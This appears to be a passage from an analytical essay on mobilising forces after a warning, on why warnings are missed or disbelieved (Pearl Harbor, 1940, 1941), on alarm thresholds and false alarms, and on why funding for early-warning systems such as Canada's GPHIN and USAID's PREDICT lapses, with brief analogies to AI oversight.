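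The equipment went out of date sooner than the organisation. The Sopwith Snipe, the main fighter of the early 1920s, needed more than ten minutes to reach 10,000 feet. The Hawker Fury of the early 1930s reached 20,000 feet in about seven and a half minutes, and was itself out of date by 1940. Careful analysis didn't always prevent this. The RAF ordered the Defiant, a fighter with a gun turret, on the assumption that German bombers would have no escort. That assumption no longer held once Germany occupied France and could send fighters from there to escort the bombers.

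### How the United States planned to mobilise

The United States relied on mobilisation for most of its history and usually started late. Morgado cites a study of ten opening battles in the US Army's wars, from the Revolution to Vietnam. The army was defeated in five and suffered very heavy losses in four of the five it won.

In the First World War, American troops did not enter major combat in large numbers until more than a year after Congress declared war. American factories made only 10% of the artillery and tanks the troops used and 20% of the aircraft. This convinced the army that it needed to plan for industry as well as soldiers. Between the wars it opened a college to teach industrial mobilisation, surveyed factories, and drew up lists of what it would need to buy.

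Even so, the United States mobilised slowly. When France fell in June 1940, the US Army Air Corps had about a tenth as many planes as Germany, and some soldiers later trained with sticks because they had no guns. Morgado criticises the interwar plans for concentrating on what to do once war began and including few practical steps to take before then. This mattered because the warning came gradually, and for about two years the country was neither at peace nor at war.

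Other countries gave the United States much of the time it needed to mobilise. Britain and France ordered American weapons before the United States entered the war, so factories were already expanding, and allies did most of the fighting while the American army trained. The country also had a great deal of idle industry after the Depression. Harrison doubts that it could easily repeat the mobilisation today, when weapons are more complex and production lines have little spare capacity. He concludes that a country can draft recruits much faster than it can equip them.

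After 1945 the United States kept large standing forces, and planning for mobilisation declined. In 1978 the Pentagon tested what remained of it in two exercises, Nifty Nugget and the smaller Petite Nugget. In Nifty Nugget, military and civilian agencies spent about three weeks simulating mobilisation for a sudden war in Europe. The services had made separate transport plans that clashed, reinforcements and supplies failed to arrive, and the United States and its allies lost the simulated war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff created an agency to coordinate deployments the next year, and a single Transportation Command followed in 1987.

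Those failures killed nobody, which makes exercises a very safe way to raise q. They also show that planners can badly overestimate q until they test their plans, since every agency in Nifty Nugget presumably thought its own plan would work.

*Long War Versus Short War* (Bahr, Ensch and colleagues, 1983) argues that planners were confusing a short warning with a short war. From 1975 to 1980, official guidance assumed that any big war would be short, which made industrial mobilisation seem pointless because the fighting would end before factories could help. But a war that starts by surprise can still last for years, and both world wars lasted far longer than planners on either side had expected.

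### Two years' warning after the Cold War

The United States returned to the mobilisation model in 1990, at least for the largest kind of war. Its intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union would need at least one to two years to rebuild the ability to attack across Europe. Tritten (1991), in *America Promises to Come Back*, explains that the government took this as two years of warning. The government planned to cut defence spending by about a quarter and disband the forces it no longer needed rather than put them in reserve. If the Soviet threat returned, it would "reconstitute" new units, and if necessary new factories, largely from the ground up. Tritten compared this to Britain's ten-year assumption.

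President George H. W. Bush announced the strategy on 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait. The plan kept enough active and reserve forces for a regional war, a much larger base than Britain had in the 1920s. It relied on two years' warning only for a global war, so the invasion didn't refute it. But the invasion was a reminder that a warning time worked out for one enemy can't be assumed to apply to others.

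Nobody found out whether two years would have been enough, because the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and the war that reconstitution was meant for never came. The 32 months that Odierno described suggest that two years might have been too short, since the army was then only adding to existing units and factories. However, a government facing a world war would presumably have moved faster.

### What has to come before the warning

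Mobilisation starts when somebody detects a threat and leaders accept it, so a country has to build its sensors and train its analysts beforehand. If it left detection to mobilisation, q in the worked example would be near zero, and the mobilisation model would cost 23 a year, more than doing nothing.

A government that cuts its standing forces should usually spend more on detection, because it then depends much more on warning. Tritten listed four conditions on which the American strategy depended, one of which was that the intelligence agencies could meet new demands. The same applies to AI, where an agency that plans to hire testers after a capability jump may have nobody to notice the jump.

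Other things also take too long to leave until later. In 1783 George Washington asked Congress for a small peacetime army, arsenals and military academies, and warned that engineers and expert artillerymen "cannot be raised in a day". Ordinary infantry could come from a well-run militia. (In June 1784 Congress authorised 80 soldiers.)

Washington's distinction is the basis of most sensible hybrids. The planner works out which items take longest to produce and pays for those early, then buys the rest, usually including mass purchases of equipment, after a warning. The early items are usually specialists, instructors, designs, prototypes and a communications network, and perhaps a slow-running production line. Many of them cost little compared with a full force, and skills and networks go out of date more slowly than aircraft do.

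The formula gives a rough test for any such item. With the figures above, raising q by 10 percentage points saves 1.6 a year, so an item that costs 1 a year pays for itself if it raises the chance of mobilising in time by more than about 6 points. An extra factory might not pass that test if leaders would take three years to accept the warning anyway. The money would then do more good if spent on better evidence or on agreeing in advance what evidence would be enough.

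Planners can also divide mobilisation into stages. Morgado describes the Graduated Mobilization Response, which the Pentagon designed after the Cold War. In its first stage, planning and preparation, the government would keep a pool of trained people, continue production at a low rate, stockpile materials, develop prototypes and check regularly that it had the legal authority to act. Later stages covered a crisis and then a national emergency or war. Bahr and colleagues had recommended a similar strategy in 1983, in which industry would mobilise step by step in response to ambiguous warning.

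Stages help because leaders usually get a series of unclear warnings rather than one clear enough to justify spending 100. An unclear warning can still justify spending 5. If it turns out to be false, the country loses 5, and 20 such mistakes cost as much as one full mobilisation on a false warning. If it is real, the country has already started and needs less time to finish.

Mobilising in stages works only if somebody has paid for the preparation. John Brinkerhoff, a former federal preparedness official, wrote in 1994 that the military services prefer "a plane or a tank in the hand" to "two in the plan". Their preference is reasonable, because a government can later cancel the plan and buy neither. A hybrid therefore needs its own budget, separate from the one for ready forces, which would otherwise tend to absorb the money.

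## Why are warnings missed or not acted on?

A country that plans to mobilise on warning can fail because it receives no warning, or because the warning doesn't persuade anyone who can act on it. Historians of surprise attack have argued for decades about which happens more often. The answer affects how to spend a fixed budget, because more sensors help with the first problem but do little for the second.

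### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Before Japan attacked the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941, the United States could read Japanese codes, and Washington had predicted most of Japan's diplomatic moves and military deployments. Some people later blamed criminally negligent officers, and others blamed a plot by the president. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) reconstructed the evidence as officials saw it at the time and reached a more mundane and more worrying explanation than either.

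Roberta Wohlstetter found that there were true signals before the attack on Pearl Harbor, but also a great deal of incomplete or conflicting information, which she called noise. Some reports suggested that Japan would move south or into Siberia. Others pointed to the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to the History News Network article *Roberta Wohlstetter*. The useful information was spread across several agencies. Some of it moved slowly through the bureaucracy, secrecy rules held back some, and nobody put it all together.

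Noise can't be the whole explanation, because Hawaii did get warnings. On 27 November Washington sent the navy's commander there a message it called a war warning. The army's commander got a similar message and prepared for sabotage. He parked his aircraft close together so that guards could watch them, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, a radar station detected the incoming planes about 50 minutes before the first bombs fell. The officer who took the call assumed they were American bombers due from California.

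Thomas Schelling, the economist who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, blamed "a poverty of expectations". People watch for the dangers they know, which may not be the likely ones. The radar officer had a harmless explanation for the planes and no reason to look for another. In a passage reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Schelling adds that people rarely act decisively until they are certain the emergency is real, by which time it is usually too late. (Real life, he noted, has no background music to announce the climax.)

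This account is awkward for anyone selling sensors, because each new sensor adds noise as well as signals.

### How analysts build a warning

Cynthia Grabo spent 30 years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense. For most of that time she also worked for the Watch Committee, an interagency group that met weekly from 1950 to 1975 to look for signs of attack. Her *Warning Intelligence* describes the method.

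Analysts start with an indicator list, which sets out the steps an enemy would probably take before attacking, such as mobilising, moving units forward and taking over civilian transport. Evidence that one of these steps is happening is called an indication. Analysts weigh all the indications together, including political ones. They can count tanks more easily than they can judge a government's intentions, and the same tanks could be there for an exercise or an invasion.

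Analysts tend to hesitate in a crisis, when more reports arrive than they can read and they can neither confirm nor refute many of them. They have to reach a judgement immediately, because even a day's delay may be too long. Grabo thinks rigorous academic training can make this harder, since it teaches people not to draw conclusions from poor evidence. Analysts also tend to assume that foreign leaders will behave as they would themselves, and those who have put a view in print don't like to change it. Their superiors have usually read less of the evidence, so they rely even more on what they already believed.

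She says a minority has usually been right in warning failures. That claim deserves some caution, because a warning failure is by definition a case where the majority was wrong, and histories rarely cover dissenters who predicted wars that never came.

Leaders often put off a decision because they expect the evidence to get clearer as an attack approaches. Grabo argues in *Strategic Warning* that it often gets weaker. The large troop movements that are hardest to hide may happen weeks or months ahead, while the last steps, such as issuing ammunition and final orders, leave little to see. A leader who waits for certainty may therefore see only a misleading lull. The date of the attack may also change. Of the 162 planned attacks in a study she cites, about 44% started late and 5% started early.

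Warning also comes in degrees. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) challenges the habit of sorting warnings into successes and failures. Japan's warning of the Soviet attack in Manchuria in August 1945 fits neither label well. The Japanese watched the build-up for about seven months and correctly concluded that the Soviet army would be ready at any time after 1 August, but they had no warning that the attack would come on the night of 8 August.

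### Two attacks that leaders didn't believe in

In the winter of 1939–40 the Dutch had an excellent source in Colonel Hans Oster, the deputy head of German counter-intelligence. He told their military attaché in Berlin about nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking Western Europe, starting with 12 November 1939. Hitler reportedly postponed the attack 29 times. Oster gave a week's notice of the final date, 10 May 1940, but by then the Dutch had heard so many warnings that, according to Grabo, they didn't alert their forces. The French ignored a firm warning from their own intelligence service on 9 May.

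Most of Oster's reports were correct when he sent them, but Hitler changed his mind afterwards, so by the usual definition Oster had given a long run of false alarms.

The Belgians did put their forces on alert, and surrendered 18 days later. *Mobilization Responses to Warning* (Mason, 1983) lists three conditions for a successful response: receiving a warning, deciding to act on it, and having the resources to do so. Belgium met the first two. Mason, a US Army officer, thought the United States had been obsessed with the first condition since Pearl Harbor and had neglected the others.

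The Soviet Union had both resources and plenty of warning when Germany attacked in June 1941. Mason says it had three times as many tanks and aircraft as Germany. Churchill wrote to Stalin personally, Soviet spies reported from Europe and Japan, German families left Moscow, and German merchant ships left Soviet ports. But Stalin believed that Hitler would negotiate before attacking, and German deception encouraged this belief. He refused to call up reserves or fully man the border defences because he feared provoking an attack. Within four weeks the Germans had advanced more than 400 miles.

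Stalin's fear was mistaken but not foolish. A false alarm meant only a wasted haul for the campsite owner. When two armies face each other, acting on a false alarm may start the war, so leaders can reasonably want more evidence.

In *Surprise Attack*, Betts argues from cases like these that intelligence services usually do give some warning, and that surprise attacks generally succeed because political leaders don't believe it. He had already argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that no reorganisation can prevent such failures, because evidence will always be ambiguous, leaders have little time, and each popular remedy brings a new problem. For instance, if analysts always report the worst case, people stop listening to them.

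Grabo agrees about worst cases but denies that failure is inevitable, because analysts usually had important evidence that somebody ignored or misread, and people can learn from that. This view is closer to Betts's than it sounds. Even if no reform will end these failures, as Betts argues, a government deciding what to buy needs only a reform that makes them rarer.

Poor intelligence collection and disbelief are also harder to separate than this debate suggests, because disbelief can cause poor collection. The United States had collected too little information on North Korea before the invasion of June 1950, and Grabo attributes this mainly to the belief that no attack would come.

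### Moving the threshold

A researcher who served in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950 reputedly said that worriers came to him every year predicting war, that he told them each time they were wrong, and that he was mistaken only twice. He was right about 96% of the time, but his forecasts were useless as warnings because he missed war both times it came.

Analysts can miss fewer attacks by raising the alarm on weaker evidence, but they will then raise more false alarms. Suppose analysts check a list of ten signs once a month, and there is one attack in 20 years. Each sign appears independently of the others, with a 60% chance in the month before an attack and a 20% chance in an ordinary month. These figures are invented, but the trade-off is general.

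| Signs needed to raise the alarm | Chance of missing the attack | False alarms in 20 years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 29 | 3% |
| 5 | 17% | 8 | 10% |
| 6 | 37% | 1.5 | 29% |
| 7 | 62% | 0.2 | 65% |

The best threshold depends on what an alert costs and how much it saves. Lowering the threshold from six signs to five catches the attack in another 20% of cases but adds about six false alarms. This is worthwhile if a timely alert averts a loss more than about 33 times the cost of the alert. Lowering it again to four signs catches the attack in only another 11% of cases and adds 21 more false alarms, so the loss averted has to be about 190 times the cost.

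Grabo thinks the navy would probably have dispersed its fleet if analysts had put the chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor at even 10%. In the table, this corresponds to raising an alarm at five signs. Commanders who adopted this rule would have to accept that nine out of ten alarms would be false, and keep dispersing the fleet even after the first eight false alarms.

Real signs are rarely independent. A large exercise can set off half the list at once, so false alarms are more common at the higher thresholds than the table shows. Analysts also have to choose when to speak. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who has seen some signals and can alert the decision-maker now or wait to learn more. Waiting should reduce false alarms, but it leaves less time to act.

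### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

Military history has many cases in which people seem to have stopped listening to warnings. For at least a year before June 1950, American intelligence received about one report a month that North Korea would attack on a particular date, and it gave the June report no more weight than the others. In May 1973, Israel's commanders thought an attack by Egypt and Syria was more likely than they did in October, when it came. A note in *Analysis, War, and Decision* says that the chief of staff, David Elazar, after being wrong in May, could no longer win arguments with the intelligence officers, even when he was right.

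Historians chose these cases because somebody ignored a last warning that was true, so the cases can't show how often false alarms do harm. Tornado warnings give better evidence because the US National Weather Service issues thousands of them, and about three quarters are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, controlling for other differences between them. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share went with 12% to 29% more deaths. Longer lead times reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms increased them, so Simmons and Sutter saw no gain from raising or lowering the threshold for issuing warnings.

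*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and did not find that false alarms made people less likely to respond to warnings. The share of a county's warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether residents said they took shelter, and residents' guesses about that share were unrelated to the real figure. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they took protective action.

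In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested how false alarms affect people's decisions. Volunteers decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Very high false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference. Giving volunteers the probability of frost improved their decisions and made them more willing to follow the advice.

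These results are hard to reconcile fully. The first study measured deaths, which matter more than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may differ in ways the study couldn't measure. It's also unclear how a county's false-alarm record would change what residents do if they don't know it. The effect on the public is probably real but moderate. It may be larger for generals and ministers, who remember each false alarm because they had to order the response and then explain it.

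Even a moderate drop in people's response to warnings after false alarms changes the choice of threshold. In the table, lowering the threshold from six signs to five raises the hit rate from 63% to 83%. If the extra false alarms made people a quarter less likely to respond, the whole gain would disappear.

### The warning-response gap

Forecasts of civil war have improved a good deal in recent decades, but action has not kept up. Monnier and colleagues, writing for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, blame several things besides the demand for certainty and the shortage of people to send. Mandates are ambiguous, so it is often unclear whose job it is to act. Agencies work separately, and nobody has agreed what level of risk should trigger what response. The warning may also show that violence is starting but not why, which leaves even a willing government unsure what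 to do.

It is hard to agree on what warning should trigger action. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* describes a planning session in which American officers tried to define the "unambiguous warning" that their plan depended on. They argued for more than 90 minutes, and whenever one officer offered a definition, all the others objected to it.

Monnier and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund paper that found that a dollar spent on preventing conflict returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet had a conflict, and up to $103 in countries that have. Those returns come from prevention, so a warning contributes to them only if somebody acts on it. Monnier and colleagues propose remedies that include clear thresholds for action, shared procedures across agencies, and flexible multi-year funding. They don't report testing these remedies in conflict prevention, but humanitarian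 agencies have tried very similar measures for floods and droughts.

### Deciding before the warning comes

In forecast-based financing, a funder and an aid agency agree in advance on a forecast threshold, a list of actions and a sum of money. When a forecast crosses the threshold, the funder releases the money without a new appeal. They still argue about how much evidence is enough, but they do it months earlier, without time pressure. AI companies' if-then commitments use the same idea.

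In July 2020, flood forecasts for the Jamuna river in Bangladesh crossed such a threshold. The UN's emergency fund released about $5 million, and the World Food Programme sent roughly $53 to each of about 23,000 households. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compared these households with similar ones the programme had not reached. Households that received the money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and three months later they were still eating better.

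The result is encouraging, though the comparison was not randomised. It was also between poor families who received $53 and those who received no money, so it shows that the money helps in a flood, but not how much of the benefit came from sending it early.

A trigger can also fail. In 2015 Malawi paid nearly $5 million for drought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency that pays when a computer model estimates enough damage. A severe drought followed, and more than six million people needed food aid. The model assumed farmers had planted a slower-growing maize than most of them had, so it estimated that around 20,000 people were affected, too few for a payout. The agency corrected the assumption and paid about $8 million, many months late.

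The World Bank's pandemic bonds had strict conditions for paying out. They paid nothing for the large Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, because too few people had died in a second country. For COVID-19 they paid about $196 million, but only in spring 2020, after the virus had spread around the world.

Automatic triggers still depend on human judgement, but the judgement is made earlier, by whoever writes the trigger, and that person can make mistakes that someone on the spot would notice. Triggers work best for hazards like river floods, where forecasters can use a long record to set the threshold. They work less well against an intelligent enemy, who may learn the threshold and stay just below it. A reasonable compromise is to release a small sum and start some cheap, reversible actions automatically when the threshold is reached, and to let named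 officials start the same actions when it is not.

### Where the next dollar should go

In the mobilisation model, q was the chance that a warning comes and leaders accept it in time. It equals h, the chance that analysts raise the alarm, multiplied by r, the chance that leaders act on it in time. If h is 0.83, as with the five-sign alarm, and r is 0.3, then q is 0.25. Perfect sensors would raise q only to 0.30, while doubling r would raise it to 0.50. In the earlier example, 10 percentage points of q were worth $1.6 million a year, so perfect sensors would be worth about $0.8 million a year and doubling r about $4 million.

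The historical cases suggest that r is often the lower of the two for military threats, although the sample over-represents famous failures. It is also usually cheaper to raise. Mason recommended that officials practise making decisions in simulated emergencies, that Congress have emergency laws drafted and ready to pass, and that one person be responsible for mobilisation planning. These measures cost far less than a satellite. The difficulty is mostly political, because leaders have to commit in advance or give some of their authority to a deputy.

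Sensors should come first when h is close to zero, as it was for tsunamis in the Indian Ocean before 2004, or when leaders reasonably ignore alarms because most of them are false. If better sensors cut the chance of each sign appearing in an ordinary month from 20% to 10%, the five-sign alarm would catch just as many attacks, but false alarms would fall from eight in 20 years to fewer than one. About two thirds of alarms would then be real, instead of one in ten, so leaders would have much more reason to believe them. Spending on sensors can therefore improve the response too, provided it makes signals more reliable and doesn't just add more of them.

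A buyer can usually find out for very little money whether people would respond to a warning in time. Someone raises a test alarm at an inconvenient hour and records how long it takes a person with authority to take useful action. If that is longer than the lead time between a warning and the threat's arrival, the buyer can pay for sensors that detect threats earlier, or for a deputy, standing orders and practice to speed up the response.

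## Why does funding lapse when nothing happens?

Even a buyer who divides the money sensibly between sensors and response has to find it again every year, and in most years there are no results to show for it. A budget committee can see what a river gauge costs, but the gauge can prevent deaths only when there is a flood, and even then the committee can't see the deaths it prevented.

People usually give three explanations for why monitoring budgets shrink. First, taxpayers pay now, while the benefit may come under a later government. Second, when officials stop an outbreak early, the danger looks smaller than it was, so they struggle to show that they saved any money. Third, much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay. Suppose a disease-monitoring network costs 10 a year and saves each of ten countries 3. Together they gain 20 after costs, but a country that paid the whole bill would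 lose 7, so each would prefer to let another pay.

### Do voters reward preparedness?

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used data on American counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 to test whether the president's party did better where it had recently spent more on disasters. They divided federal disaster spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. They compared each county with itself over time, allowing for national swings.

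Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote in a county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. On the study's scale, the margin of error allows for a gain at most about a sixth as large as the one from relief.

Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

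Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness spending. A 1% increase, or about $6.7 million over two election cycles, was associated with about $49 million less damage in the next cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Including later years, discounted for interest and depreciation, raises the estimate to about $15 per dollar.

The often-quoted $15 is a weak basis for buying a warning system. The standard error implies that the return in one cycle could be from about $1.60 to $13. The $15 is also an average, and the next dollar would probably return less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first. When Healy and Malhotra looked separately at spending meant to improve disaster response, such as training and emergency management, they found no clear effect on damage. Their damage figures cover only property and crops, so they would leave out most of what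 a good evacuation achieves.

They then checked why voters might ignore preparedness. If the trouble was that a later president gets the credit, voters should at least reward projects that start and finish within one term, but they didn't. Larger projects did no better. The clearest pattern was in relief, where only money paid directly to individuals won votes, while grants for things like clearing debris won none. (Almost no preparedness money goes to individuals, so nobody knows whether a cheque for it would work.)

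Voters may be less short-sighted than lapses in funding suggest. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would put relief first. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention, and support held up after people read opposing arguments. Survey respondents don't have to pay for what they choose, but the researchers also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

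The two results are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely hear who paid for it. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly think their constituents care more about relief than prevention, so legislators have little reason to publicize prevention. A study described in Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) similarly attributes opposition to missing or mistaken information rather than a lack of experience with disasters.

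One federal programme, Project Impact, did advertise. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each and involved local businesses and leaders in planning. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in those counties than elsewhere. This only suggests that the programme won votes, because officials didn't choose the communities at random. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck near Seattle, where people credited the programme with limiting the damage.

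### When a quiet record looks like proof

Leaders can also ignore a danger they have heard about and believe in. *How firms can overcome the 'paradox of preparedness'* (Day and Dennis, 2022) uses that phrase to mean that when a warning is credible but its timing is uncertain, people will most likely do nothing. In 2015 Dennis and his team warned New Zealand's government and companies that a pandemic could cut their supply chains, and recommended some cheap preparations. Neither the government nor the companies made noticeable changes. Dennis partly blames his own report, which was dense and had no video or press release. A better report would probably have helped a little, but it still couldn't have predicted when a pandemic would come.

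Toyota prepared for shortages after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan had disrupted its supplies. It required suppliers to hold up to six months' worth of computer chips. In the first half of 2021, during the chip shortage, Toyota ran at 92% of capacity while Ford and General Motors ran at 60%.

People cannot learn from a disaster that kills everyone. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025), a blog post, imagines one civilisation that pays to watch for asteroids and deflect them, and another that ignores them. The first deflects a few. Until an asteroid destroys the second, both conclude that their policy works. If a hundred civilisations that ignored asteroids each faced a 1% chance of destruction a year, about 60 would survive 50 years, with nothing in their own history to suggest that they had needed telescopes.

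Survivors would have a clean record whether the chance of disaster was high or one in a billion, so the record is poor evidence of safety and doesn't show that the danger is large.

Survivors of floods and epidemics pay less attention to the threat as time passes. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed a little, but probably not enough to explain the drop.

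### How countries detect outbreaks

Health agencies use two main kinds of surveillance. In indicator-based surveillance, clinics and laboratories send in regular counts of known diseases. The data are reliable but can arrive slowly, especially where there are few clinics. In event-based surveillance, analysts search news stories, rumours and other informal reports for signs of something unusual and try to verify them.

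The common "7-1-7" target is for health workers to detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the authorities within one more day, and complete the first response within another seven.

*Early Outbreak Detection and Control, and Prepandemic Preparedness*, a chapter by Archer, Lee and colleagues in the Disease Control Priorities series, compares 12 Ebola outbreaks detected between 2013 and 2022. Nine were confirmed within 33 days, and none of those reached 150 cases. The West African outbreak took 110 days to confirm, caused 28,610 reported cases, and cost international donors at least $1.8 billion. An outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo took 93 days to confirm and caused 3,470 cases. Speed surely mattered, but some of the difference must come from local conditions. A country that confirms Ebola late often has too few clinics to control it, and eastern Congo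 was also at war.

Archer and colleagues put the economic cost of COVID-19 in the tens of trillions of dollars. They also report an estimate by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank that good preparedness for health emergencies would cost about $30 billion a year, $10 billion more than the world was spending. If a pandemic costing $10 trillion came in 2% of years, the expected loss would be $200 billion a year, and the extra $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut that loss by 5%.

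It is much less certain whether it would. The $30 billion covers far more than detection, and Archer and colleagues say very few economic evaluations of disease surveillance exist. Most of those cover a single disease. They also point out that surveillance, like the campsite gauge, can't be worth more than the measures it guides.

### What happened to Canada's early-warning network

Canada built one of the first event-based systems, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), in the late 1990s. Its software collects about 7,000 articles a day and discards about half. Analysts working in nine languages read the rest and decide which deserve attention. They can alert subscribers in Canada and abroad to a serious threat.

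Canada did not shut GPHIN down before COVID-19, although people sometimes say it did. Cindy Evans of the Public Health Agency of Canada denied the shutdown in March 2021 and said that GPHIN had continued "without reductions" (openparliament.ca, 2021). The figures in the agency's *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (2021) support her denial, but only partly support her claim that there were no reductions.

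| Fiscal year | Staff (full-time equivalents) | Spending (millions of Canadian dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 16.4 | 3.1 |
| 2015–16 | 12.8 | 4.1 |
| 2018–19 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| 2019–20 | 10.9 | 2.8 |

Spending on GPHIN went up and down without a clear trend, while its staff fell by a third. Some of that fall may reflect accounting, because the agency counts temporary workers as an operating expense. Officials had to reconstruct these figures by hand because GPHIN had no budget line of its own.

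The more serious loss was the drop in alerts. The Auditor General of Canada (2021) found that GPHIN issued 21 to 61 alerts a year from 2015 to 2018. In 2018 the agency began to require approval from senior managers, and GPHIN then issued one alert in 2019 and one in 2020, neither about COVID-19. Some senior managers had worried that foreign readers would mistake alerts for official Canadian positions, and some who oversaw the system couldn't describe what alerts were for.

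This probably made little difference to how early anyone learned of COVID-19. A GPHIN analyst spotted the first reports on the evening of 30 December 2019, the same day as other systems, and they went into the next morning's report to Canadian officials. The review panel found no evidence that GPHIN could have detected the outbreak sooner. But the agency later assessed the risk without considering the chance of a pandemic, although its own plan called for this. Canada had paid for sensors and analysts for two decades but had let the process for getting warnings from analysts to decision-makers deteriorate, a problem that a budget table alone would not have shown.

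### PREDICT and what came after

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched PREDICT in 2009 to find dangerous animal viruses before they spread to people. Over ten years, its teams sampled bats, rodents and primates, found around a thousand new viruses, and trained laboratory staff in more than 30 countries. The program cost about $200 million. Its second five-year term ended in September 2019, about three months before the first reports of COVID-19. USAID paid for a six-month extension in April 2020.

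PREDICT's funding ended shortly before the covid-19 pandemic, but continuing it might not have helped much, because the programme catalogued viruses in animals and wasn't built to spot outbreaks in people. The virologists Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen had argued in 2018 that such a catalogue couldn't be used to predict which virus would cause the next pandemic, and that the money would be better spent on monitoring people where they mix with animals. USAID started a $125 million successor in 2021 and ended it ahead of schedule in 2023, after critics warned that collecting unknown viruses could itself start an outbreak. Funders sometimes have better reasons for stopping a programme than a loss of interest. USAID itself closed in 2025, after the government had cancelled most of its programmes.

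The COVID-19 pandemic brought funding for new disease monitoring. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) started a national wastewater monitoring system in September 2020. Infected people shed virus into the sewers whether or not they see a doctor, so a few samples can cover a whole city. A year later, the CDC began collecting nose swabs from arriving air passengers who volunteered, and it later added wastewater from aircraft. Laboratories sequence the samples to look for new variants.

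Most wastewater tests look for particular germs, so they miss any that nobody has thought to test for. Metagenomic monitoring instead sequences all the genetic material in a sample, so analysts can look for unfamiliar sequences. It costs more per sample and can easily miss a rare virus among the bacteria.

Some of this funding shrank as soon as the emergency faded. England stopped its wastewater programme in spring 2022. For fiscal 2026, the White House proposed cutting the CDC's wastewater system from about $125 million a year to about $25 million, while requesting $52 million for a new "biothreat radar" to detect unfamiliar germs. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion, after the United States announced it would leave.

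Cutting wastewater monitoring sites can be reasonable. Archer and colleagues recommend checking the evidence on new technologies before expanding them, and keeping basic reporting by clinics and laboratories as the priority. A dense network set up in a pandemic may well have more sites than it needs, but a cut of 80% in one year would be a poor way to find out which ones are unnecessary.

### What Kerr County spent its money on

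Kerr County did not pay $1 million for flood sensors, although in 2021 it received about $10 million in federal pandemic relief that it could have spent on them. Some residents wanted the county to send the money back because they distrusted the Biden administration. The commissioners kept it and spent most of it on a new radio system for the emergency services and on staff pay.

That choice was defensible, since deputies and firefighters use radios every day, while a flood gauge might go years without giving an alarm that matters. It also shows how a warning system can lose funding to something useful even if no one decides that floods aren't dangerous.

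At a hearing in Kerrville at the end of July 2025, state legislators asked why the river authority had lowered its tax rate when it had money in reserve. Before the flood, the state had offered the project only a small grant and a loan. In September 2025, it set aside about $50 million for sirens and gauges across the flooded region and required sirens in the places most at risk.

### Ways to make the money last

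A legal mandate makes it harder for officials to forget a task, but it doesn't guarantee funding, as the history of NASA's asteroid survey shows. A mandate can also lead evaluators to measure the wrong thing. The International Health Regulations require 196 countries to maintain the capacity to detect outbreaks. In 2018, outside evaluators gave Canada the highest possible score for surveillance and called GPHIN's work the cornerstone of its early warning. That same year, the Public Health Agency of Canada changed the rule for approving GPHIN's alerts, and in 2019 GPHIN issued only one. A better mandate would require regular tests of whether warnings reach someone who can act on them.

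Multi-year funds protect a programme from a single bad budget, but not from a long period without a threat. If a threat arrives in 2% of years, a five-year fund has about a 90% chance of expiring before one arrives. PREDICT received two five-year terms of funding. Funds therefore last longer if their managers can show results that don't depend on a disaster, such as detection times and drill results, and if the decision to renew comes well before the money runs out.

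An insurance-style levy automatically collects money from those who benefit. France has charged one on property insurance since 1995 to pay for preventing damage from natural hazards. Within a country, such a levy partly solves the problem of people benefiting without paying. However, governments may want to use this reliable revenue for other purposes. Since 2021 the proceeds have gone into France's general budget, and parliament decides each year how much to spend on prevention. The law therefore needs to reserve the money for prevention as well as require the charge.

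A levy would be hard to apply to GPHIN because over half of the subscribers to its database are abroad and use it for free. Canada could charge them, but many might drop out, and Canada is safer if other countries spot outbreaks early.

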